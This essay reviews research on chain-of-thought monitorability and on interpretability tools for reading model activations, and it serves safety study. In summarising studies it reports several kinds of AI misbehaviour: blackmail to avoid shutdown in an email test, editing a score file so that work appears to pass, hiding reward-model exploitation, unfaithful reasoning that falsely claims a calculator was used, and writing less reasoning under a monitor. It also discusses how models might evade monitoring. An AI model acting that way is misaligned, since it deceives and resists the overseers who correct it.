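The first proxy for monitorability, how well models can control their chains of thought, looked reassuring in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply,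 but still did not comply. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, the paper by Lee, He and colleagues on the same study, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers, so it understood the instructions.

Six months later, the score had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to the trade news site Forkast. If the two tests are comparable, Astra controls its reasoning about as well as Sonnet 4.5 controlled its answers.

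AISI also found, according to 凤凰网, that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still find it hard to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave the models explicit instructions in its test, and has no figures on how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. This does not show that the agents were hiding something, but it does mean that how much reasoning they write depends on the circumstances.

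### Reasoning without writing

To measure the second proxy, researchers ask a model for an immediate answer and rate each problem by how long a person would need to solve it. In AISI's tests, Astra solved competition maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take more than about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks, using 37 benchmarks. It estimates that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning, meaning the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

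The estimate of 15 to 40 minutes depends on the bold assumption that Astra would fail every one of 10 imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours. The researchers added these because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the real benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to locate its limit. On the short-answer tasks, this lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. The estimate is also for a 50% success rate. At 80%, it falls to about a minute and a half.

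The improvement also appears on real tasks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 39% of the competition maths questions and Astra answered 77%. The score rose from 44% to 100% on a benchmark of causal reasoning, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku.

### Why the proxies are rising

In November, OpenAI published a study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). Unwritten reasoning improves with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Control over the chain of thought can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models.

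The finding about reinforcement learning appears to conflict with the March study, in which more reinforcement learning was associated with less control. But the March evidence came from a single small model trained on mathematics, whose score fell by more than a factor of ten. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards.

The finding about perplexity is harder to act on, because pretraining is meant to reduce perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and wants every frontier company to publish its own figures. Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

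The argument from necessity depends partly on architecture. Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it passes activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. An 80-layer network that made three passes could take 240 successive steps instead of 80. It would still have to write out longer reasoning, but it could do more before it had to write.

Some of the decline may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for instance through training against a monitor. Such training can make a model more inclined to write its reasoning down. It is less clear how it could make the model need to, because a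 model that can solve a problem without writing will presumably still be able to.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Astra's release started a public argument about these measurements. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 position paper and has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Under an EU code of practice, the reporting that the paper requested is now a filing to the European AI Office. The post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI is relying mainly on a safeguard it knows is weakening, and quotes Pachocki's statement that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

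OpenAI does not dispute the decline, and The Stack reports that AISI's independent review confirmed it. On its launch page, OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. It says Astra still struggles to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. It also says that most of the worrying results come from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

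The first reply makes the fair but limited point that being able to evade a monitor is different from trying to. The comparison of flags is weaker, because a model that is harder to monitor may receive fewer flags even if it misbehaves just as often. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

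Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much thought serious misbehaviour requires. In the comments on the time-horizon estimate, one reader argued that even four minutes' worth of hidden planning is enough to decide to look for a way out. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes' worth would not be enough for ambitious long-term plans if companies oversee their models competently, but still found the trend extremely concerning. Korbak and colleagues had left this question open in 2025. They thought many of the worst harms would need extended reasoning, but some dangerous actions would not.

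### Decisions short enough to leave unwritten

The calculations in decision theory's standard problems are short. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the prompt can supply the four payoffs and the probability p that the copies choose alike. An agent following EDT needs four multiplications, a few additions and subtractions, and one comparison, which a person could do in a minute or two. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on an arithmetic benchmark without writing any steps, and Astra does the same on causal reasoning. No published measurement covers this exact calculation, but a frontier model can very probably do it without writing out the steps.

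If so, what a model writes about such a choice comes from its propensity to put its reasoning into words. A monitor cannot rule out an effect of p just because the reasoning doesn't mention it, and a model that stops writing out expected values may still be calculating them.

An intervention test could measure how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its choices. Suppose a model cooperates in 6 of 30 games at p = 0.6 and in 24 of 30 games at p = 0.9. Raising p increased its cooperation rate from 20% to 80%, so p affects the choice. The researcher then gives a monitor the reasoning and asks whether p influenced each decision. If the monitor does no better than chance, the reasoning doesn't reveal p's influence, and the researcher has to look for it in the activations.

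Monitoring is more likely to work on longer problems. When several agents each have to predict what the others will predict, the reasoning takes more successive steps, and at some point even Astra would have to write some of them down. A chain of thought may therefore be a better guide to how a model reasons through a complicated negotiation than to why it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

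## How far can current tools read a frontier model's computation?

If a model can choose without writing out its reasons, researchers have to look for those reasons in its activations. How well they can do this depends partly on access. Anyone can record the activations of an open-weight model, but outsiders usually get only text from a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude. Much of the published work on the internal workings of highly capable models therefore comes from Anthropic.

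### What each tool can establish

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one quantity from the activations, such as the probability that two copies will choose alike. Probes take little compute, but they find only quantities that someone thought to look for, and the model may not use those quantities. Steering tests more directly whether the model uses a quantity. The researcher adds a vector to the activations, or removes one, and observes what the model does. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, as the interchange interventions of causal abstraction do.

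To use these tools, researchers need some idea of what the model represents. Single neurons rarely reveal this, because most respond to several unrelated things. So researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. They then work out what a feature represents by reading the passages on which it is most active.

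| Tool | What it gives the researcher | What a good result establishes | Strong model studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The value of one chosen quantity | The activations contain that information | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Steering | Behaviour with a direction added or removed | Changing that direction changes behaviour | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Activation patching | Behaviour with activations from another run | The copied activations affect the output | Claude Opus 4.5 |
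| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | Which patterns are present, but not their effects | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Attribution graph | Links between features for one output token | A hypothesis about the steps, to test by intervention | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | A concept is present in a form the model could put into words | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Activation-to-text system | Sentences about an activation | A hypothesis that needs checking by other means | Claude Opus 4.6 |

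Opus 4.6 is the most capable model in the table, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since. The most detailed attribution graphs are of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024.

### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is meant to show how one active feature leads to another as the model produces a single output token, which a list of active features does not show. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. They train it to match the original layers' outputs with few active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical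 token.

The strength of a link in the graph is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the second feature. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.3, the "Texas" feature contributes 0.6 to the "say Austin" feature's input. That input is the sum of the contributions from all sources. The contributions can be added this way only because the researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed at the values they had on that prompt.

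*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the real model with California features, it answered Sacramento. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route. A model's answer to Newcomb's problem could likewise combine recall and calculation.

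Graphs can also reveal that a model used a different method from the one it describes. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimated the sum along one path and computed its last digit along another, then combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

### Planning the end of a line

Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break. Features for the sound of "it" had activated both. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to write most of the second line without a plan and choose a rhyme at the end.

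The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". The same intervention had no effect at any other token, so the experiment showed where the plan was active as well as what it contained.

They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word 70% of the time. They had found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Either Haiku does not always plan, or the substitute lacks features for some of the words Haiku plans.

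This is good evidence that a model can represent a future outcome and choose earlier steps to reach it. But the plan covered one line, and the evidence doesn't show in any detail how the model chose "rabbit" over "habit", which is the kind of comparison involved in deciding between acts.

### Working backwards from an answer

In another experiment, the user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku has no calculator and cannot compute such a cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

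The written steps go from the cosine to the answer, but the graph showed the model working backward from the answer in the user's hint. The 4 in the hint and the 5 in the problem fed into features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted 0.8 as the cosine. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

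In a comparison problem, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, and Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. On the cosine problem without a hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, but the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

The same pattern could occur in a decision problem. Suppose a model has to estimate the probability that a copy will match its choice, in a game where cooperating has the higher expected payoff if that probability is above 0.75. The model might settle on cooperating first and then write down 0.8 to justify it. The text would look like an evidential calculation even though the choice had produced the probability. An attribution graph could in principle show this influence of the choice on the estimate.

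Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about what they would find when they chose the cosine problem, so this example doesn't show how often graphs would catch unfaithful reasoning that nobody suspected. They also could not explain why Haiku attended to the hint, because their method holds attention patterns fixed. It traces what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

### How much the graphs leave out

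Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small part of what the model does. The substitute is also an imperfect copy, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for a smaller 18-layer model. When the substitute replaced all of the 18-layer model's feed-forward layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the prompts in a test set that excluded easy predictions.

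To make up the difference, Ameisen and colleagues add "error nodes" to each graph. The graph then reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. An exact match doesn't guarantee that the graph and the model use the same mechanism. When the researchers made the same change to both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more over later layers.

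Letting features write to many layers at once is one source of divergence. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version of the method with a separate substitute for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed that chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may hide real steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results. This error would be serious in a study of decisions, because it could make a multi-step comparison of expected values look like a collection of simple cues.

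Scale is another obstacle. Each graph explains one token, and a trained researcher typically needs an hour or two to understand it. At one hour each, reading the graphs for a 5,000-token chain of thought would take about two and a half years of full-time work. A researcher could skip the routine tokens, but would first have to know which ones mattered. Outsiders can build graphs too, but Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list only small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, as supported by one widely used open library.

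### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that requires far fewer resources to apply. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it was about to. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. For each layer, they calculate:

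J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], for t′ at or after t

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each component of the final layer changes when a researcher nudges each component of layer ℓ. E means the average over token positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h(ℓ), they multiply it by this average and convert the result into a probability for each token in the vocabulary:

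lens = softmax( W × norm( J(ℓ) × h(ℓ) ) )

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for tokens. The function norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later.

Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts separates a concept from its use in a single prompt. Suppose pushing an activation in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in most contexts. The same push raises "eight" by 3 in a question about legs but has no effect on it elsewhere. The Jacobian from that question alone would rank "eight" first, while the average would rank "spider" first.

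### Swapping an unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, they swapped the activation's coordinates for "spider" and "ant". If those were 3 and 0.2, for example, the swap would subtract 2.8 times the spider vector and add 2.8 times the ant vector, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

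In a larger test with 50 two-step questions, replacing the unspoken intermediate concept with a random alternative produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, by about 17% at the median. This suggests that the model computed the answer from the concept, and that the swap didn't change the answer merely because the ant vector already contained some "6".

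The researchers also built separate probes for the unspoken concepts and split each probe into the part the lens can express and the remainder. The part within the lens carried only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance but had most of the effect on the answer. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the lens coordinates, swapping it changed the answer in only 6% of trials.

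The lens also showed rhyme planning, which attribution graphs had already found in an older model. The word "fight" was prominent in the lens at the start of a line that Sonnet 4.5 ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. The finding is more credible because two methods with different weaknesses agree on it.

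In one experiment, researchers gave the model a history of choices between A and B, told it whether the latest outcome had made it "happy" or "sad", and told it to consider repeating or switching. The lens showed words for repeating after a happy outcome and for switching after a sad one. Swapping these representations reversed the choice in both directions. The researchers had thus identified an internal plan that caused the choice, though the prompt had named both possible strategies.

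### What survives without these representations

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the combinations of a few lens vectors, typically up to 25, that an activation can contain. They suppressed it by removing the ten strongest lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The heaviest version of this suppression reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero, but it barely affected performance on multiple-choice tests, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

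Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. This supports the idea that written reasoning can replace computation that would otherwise happen in the activations.

Some tasks do not need the J-space even when the relevant concept is in it. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Hugging Face's *J-Space* interprets this as evidence that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning.

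The difference between these routes suggests a test for decision problems. If a model recalls a stock answer to Newcomb's problem, suppressing the J-space might not change the answer. If the model instead compares expected values without writing them down, suppression should disrupt the comparison. The test would not be decisive, because suppression also lowered scores on TriviaQA, a factual recall benchmark, and might therefore remove a stock answer too.

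### Strategic concepts in alignment tests

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, "leverage" and part of the word "blackmail" appeared in the lens as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared as it read the shutdown announcement. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did.

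The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. The researchers removed the lens vectors for these and related words, then ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The model's reasoning stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7%), up from 0 of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the good behaviour, though the model still refused on ethical grounds in most runs.

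The intervention is stronger evidence than the words alone. Gurnee and colleagues take "leverage" and "threatening" as signs that the model was considering coercion, but a model that merely recognised a temptation to blackmail might produce the same list. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method finds something significant, but warns that it is easy to over-interpret results analysed after the fact.

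Tests with planted goals reduce this problem, because the researchers know what they should find. One model had learned to exploit the biases of the reward models that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of its answers, even on unrelated questions, but never in a comparison model without the goal. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier used attribution graphs on a model with the same kind of hidden goal, and found a feature for reward-model biases active in all 100 of their test dialogues.

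In an audit before its release, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false figures. The edit was visible in the transcript, so the lens mainly added evidence about how the model represented what it was doing.

### What the workspace comparison adds

The paper's title refers to a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory, agree in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space makes information widely available in this way. For instance, a single swap from France to China changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

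They also proposed tests of what the representations do. In one, a passage hinted at France without naming it, and the model was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the France vector from late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from earlier layers hardly changed how often the model said "France" when told to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different one. A concept can therefore be active because the model needs it to avoid saying the word, so finding "defect" in the lens would not by itself show that a model was inclined to defect.

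Dehaene and Naccache thought the reported capacity of about 25 vectors was high compared with human working memory, and suspected that many of the vectors were facets of one idea. Further experiments supported their view. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the relevant layers, and only one or two in any single layer. This limit need not prevent a model from comparing several options, since attention can retrieve payoffs from the prompt as needed.

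They consider the lack of recurrent activity a key difference from the brain, although successive layers and written tokens can partly replace recurrence. GPT-6 Astra's reported recurrent depth would narrow the difference, but nobody appears to have published lens results for such a model.

### What the lens cannot read

The basic lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it misses or splits concepts that need several tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "expected value" presumably would too. Gurnee and colleagues have tried extending the lens to longer phrases, but they think these extensions need improvement.

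The lens also lists items without showing how they relate. Suppose "cooperate", "defect", "0.8" and "0.2" all appeared in its output while a model considered the game between copies. The list would not show which value belonged to which act, and an evidential calculation depends on that pairing.

Readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers do not know whether the model has nothing it could put into words at that stage or whether the lens misses it. Even in the middle layers, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations. The swap experiments show that this part matters a great deal for some kinds of reasoning, but the rest includes automatic computations that also affect behaviour, which might include a well-practised response to a familiar dilemma.

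The lens may not read numbers reliably, which matters particularly for decision theory. Of 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 gave the intended answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that does not match the vectors for number words. But when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking in the right order, and activation patching confirmed the layers at which each mattered. Researchers would have to check whether the lens works for the numbers in a given decision problem before relying on it.

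Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved version, the J++ lens, in October. The original average weights every token position equally, including some that contribute mostly noise. The new method sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and learns how to weight them, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad ones. It also changes how the Jacobians are computed, to make early layers clearer, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original. They present the work as preliminary. Even with a better average, the lens still produces a list of words without the relations between them.

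### Translating activations into sentences

Other systems describe activations in full sentences, which can express such relations. *Activation Oracles* (2025), for example, trains a copy of a language model to accept activations as an extra input and answer questions about them. It reports results for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, after training on about a million examples.

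However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and base its answer on that text. Suppose a researcher asks why a model cooperated with its copy. The oracle could recover the payoffs from the activation, work out for itself that EDT recommends cooperating, and give this as the reason. The answer would sound right even if the model had never reasoned this way.

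Many oracle answers are also too generic to check, including about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which studied oracles for Qwen3 models. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for specific concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a predictor's accuracy doesn't show that the model ignores it.

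*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a system that turns an activation into a written description and, as a built-in check, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the information. A close match does not show that every sentence in the description is true or that the model uses the information.

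The method has still proved useful for finding things to investigate. Anthropic used it to audit Opus 4.6 before release. Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it to AI agents tasked with finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Gurnee and colleagues consider such methods more expressive than the lens, but also more compute-intensive and more likely to invent content.

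### What these tools could reveal about a decision

A researcher studying the game between copies could combine several of these tools. A natural language autoencoder might suggest that the model is thinking about whether its copy will reason the same way. The lens could show where words such as "same" or "identical" become active, and swapping them for "different" or "independent" could test whether these words affect the choice. If the model then defected, the researcher would have evidence that a representation of similarity contributes to cooperation. If the model were small enough, an attribution graph might add a few of the links between that representation and the choice.

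This would rule out some explanations, such as a fixed answer that ignores similarity, but it would leave open whether the model weighs similarity against the payoffs, as EDT requires, or treats "same" as a cue to cooperate. To find out, the researcher would still need to swap the probability and the payoffs, and trace the comparison between them.

Nobody has published an account this complete of a long deliberation in a frontier model. The best-documented computations, such as finding how many legs a spider has or evaluating a short sum, take two or three steps. In a deliberation of several thousand tokens, the model writes down some results, retrieves others through attention, and may reverse an earlier conclusion. Attribution graphs do not explain why attention retrieves one result and not another, and Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space.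 A model would take up one consideration, such as its similarity to its copy, and leave out another at those points.

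## What has been found inside models about value, preference and risk?

To weigh similarity against the payoffs, a model needs a value for each outcome, a probability for each outcome, and a way to compare the totals. Researchers have looked for these inside language models, though seldom with decision theory in mind. Most studied open-weight models well below the frontier.

When offered a gamble or a sure amount, stronger models mostly choose whichever has the higher expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99% of trials when its expected value was higher and in 3% when it was lower. The figures were 84% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 83% and 54% for the older GPT-4o mini. When the two options had equal expected values, GPT-5.2 took the gamble only 28% of the time, so something other than expected value also affects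 its choices.

Caution about a gamble is harder to interpret. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected value is infinite, yet people will pay only a little to play. A model that also offers a little may have reasoned about the risk or learned that sensible answers to such questions are small numbers. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on variants of the game. When the game was capped or repeated, many models' answers moved towards exact mathematical limits. Changing the player's wealth or occupation often had weak or inconsistent effects. Those models seem to have responded more to the game's rules than to the player's circumstances.

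### Fitting utilities to choices

Before looking for a value inside a model, researchers need an outside measure of what the model values. *Utility Engineering* (2025) supplied the usual method. A model chooses between many pairs of options, and researchers find the set of utilities that makes those choices most likely. The standard formula, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, is:

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) )

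Here μ is an option's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies between occasions, and Φ uses the bell curve to convert the result into a probability. If the square root equals 1, the model should choose A about 84% of the time when A's average utility is higher by 1, and about 98% of the time when it is higher by 2.

A utility fitted in this way need not be the U in the expected-value formula. Suppose a model prefers $100 to $10 exactly as reliably as it prefers $1,000 to $100. The fit will space the three amounts evenly, for example at 0, 1 and 2. If those numbers were also the model's U, it would be indifferent between a guaranteed $100 and an even chance of $10 or $1,000. Its choices between guaranteed amounts don't imply this indifference, so researchers have to test for it with gambles.

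### A preference vector in Gemma and Qwen

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal counterpart of such utilities in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They gave the model two tasks at a time and had it choose which one to complete. They then fitted a utility for each task from these choices.

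They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the residual stream at the end of the prompt:

predicted utility = w · x + b

The activation is x, and Gilg and colleagues call the learned weights w the preference vector. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

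A probe could do this well by detecting the type of task rather than the model's attitude to it. To check, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents what a task is about. This second probe predicted the utilities less well for both models. They also kept the tasks fixed and changed the model's attitude with instructions such as "You adore cheese." Changes in the first probe's scores correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95 on the relevant tasks. In a harder test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the character the model was playing. The task that matched the new sentence had the largest shift in probe score of all 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

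The preference vector measures how much a model favours doing a task, not how it would decide within the task. In the study, one of a power-seeking character's favourite tasks opens with two boxes and is apparently a version of Newcomb's problem. The vector could show that this character likes the puzzle, but not which boxes it would take.

### What a change of persona does

A persona is a character that the model plays. Gilg and colleagues tested whether each persona has its own preference vector or all personas share one. They wrote pairs of harmful and benign responses into the conversation as if the model had produced them, and read the probe at the end. With no persona prompt, the probe scored Gemma's benign responses 4.52 higher than the harmful ones. When the prompt told Gemma to be a man who enjoys cruelty, the harmful responses scored 1.15 higher. The text-encoder probe still scored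 the benign ones higher, so the words of the conversation were not enough to produce the reversal. However, in Qwen, and in Gemma when the researchers read the probe after the user's message, the gap shrank towards zero but did not reverse.

The probe also predicted the choices of personas it had not been trained on. The cruel persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's tastes should have done worse than chance. Instead, its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the cruel persona's utilities. This is a weak prediction, but in all 42 pairings of different personas, the probe did better than the similarity of the two personas' tastes would suggest.

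The sharing may be limited to personas created by a prompt. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's parameters, probes hardly transferred between that character and the ordinary assistant, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other. Findings about one persona's decisions may therefore have little bearing on a version of the same model with different training.

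### Pushing the preference vector, and removing it

The researchers steered Gemma's choice between two tasks by adding the vector to the activations at the first task's words and subtracting it from the activations at the second's. The probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% at the most negative steering strength to about 99% at the most positive. Steering only one of the two tasks produced about half that change in probability. Even the strongest steering was only 6% of the typical size of an activation, and random directions of the same size had no effect. The researchers settled on this range of strengths after seeing the results, so the exact figures are exploratory.

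The same method failed in Qwen. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences slightly better than Gemma's, but the largest swing in Qwen was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, and such models may respond less to a push along a single direction.

Gemma can also choose without the vector. When the researchers removed it from every token, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Other directions probably also carry the information Gemma needs, although removing one direction out of 5,376 may simply be too small a change to matter.

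Gilg and colleagues also looked for a representation of the choice itself in Gemma. They ran a pair of tasks in one order, copied the activations at the token that ends the user's message, and pasted them into a run with the order reversed. This flipped the model's choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. In a smaller follow-up, the flip rate was about 84% with the original tasks and about 31% when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated ones. Part of the information at this token is therefore which position to choose, regardless of the tasks, and this part holds the result of a comparison without the values that went into it.

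Together these experiments suggest that Gemma makes the choice in stages. Pushing the tasks' tokens has the most effect in layers 17 to 26, and intervening on the final token changes the choice mostly in layers 28 to 34. Somewhere between these two stages, the model turns information about two tasks into a choice of one, but nobody has traced how. The tasks also had no uncertain outcomes, so the model had no probabilities to weigh.

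### Values learned from rewards

Another kind of value comes from experience. In reinforcement learning, an action value is the total reward an agent expects if it takes a given action and then acts well, with later rewards counting for less. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for action values in Llama 3 70B while it learned a game from its prompt, with its parameters fixed. In each round the model chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again and received points. Its choices fitted a method called Q-learning better than they fitted a version that cared only about immediate rewards. Q-learning updates each action value Q by the rule:

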